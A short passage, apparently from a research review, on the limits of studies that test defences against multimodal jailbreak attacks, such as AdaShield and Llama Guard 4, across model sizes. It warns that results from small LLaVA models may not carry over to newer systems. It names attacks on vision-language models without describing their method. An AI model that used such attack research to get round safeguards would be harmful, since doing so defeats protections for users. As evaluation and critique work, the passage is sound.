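Most of these size comparisons use 2023 versions of LLaVA at 7B and 13B. Qwen3-VL, from late 2025, is the newest family tested with a defence at several sizes, and the largest model tested was 30B. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026) tests published defences, including AdaShield and Llama Guard 4, on newer commercial models such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Seed 2.0. But developers rarely publish the sizes of commercial models, so such tests can't isolate the effect of size.

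The models most people use in late 2026 are newer and more capable than nearly all of these. Extrapolating to them from the two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 would be unsafe, especially for disguised requests.
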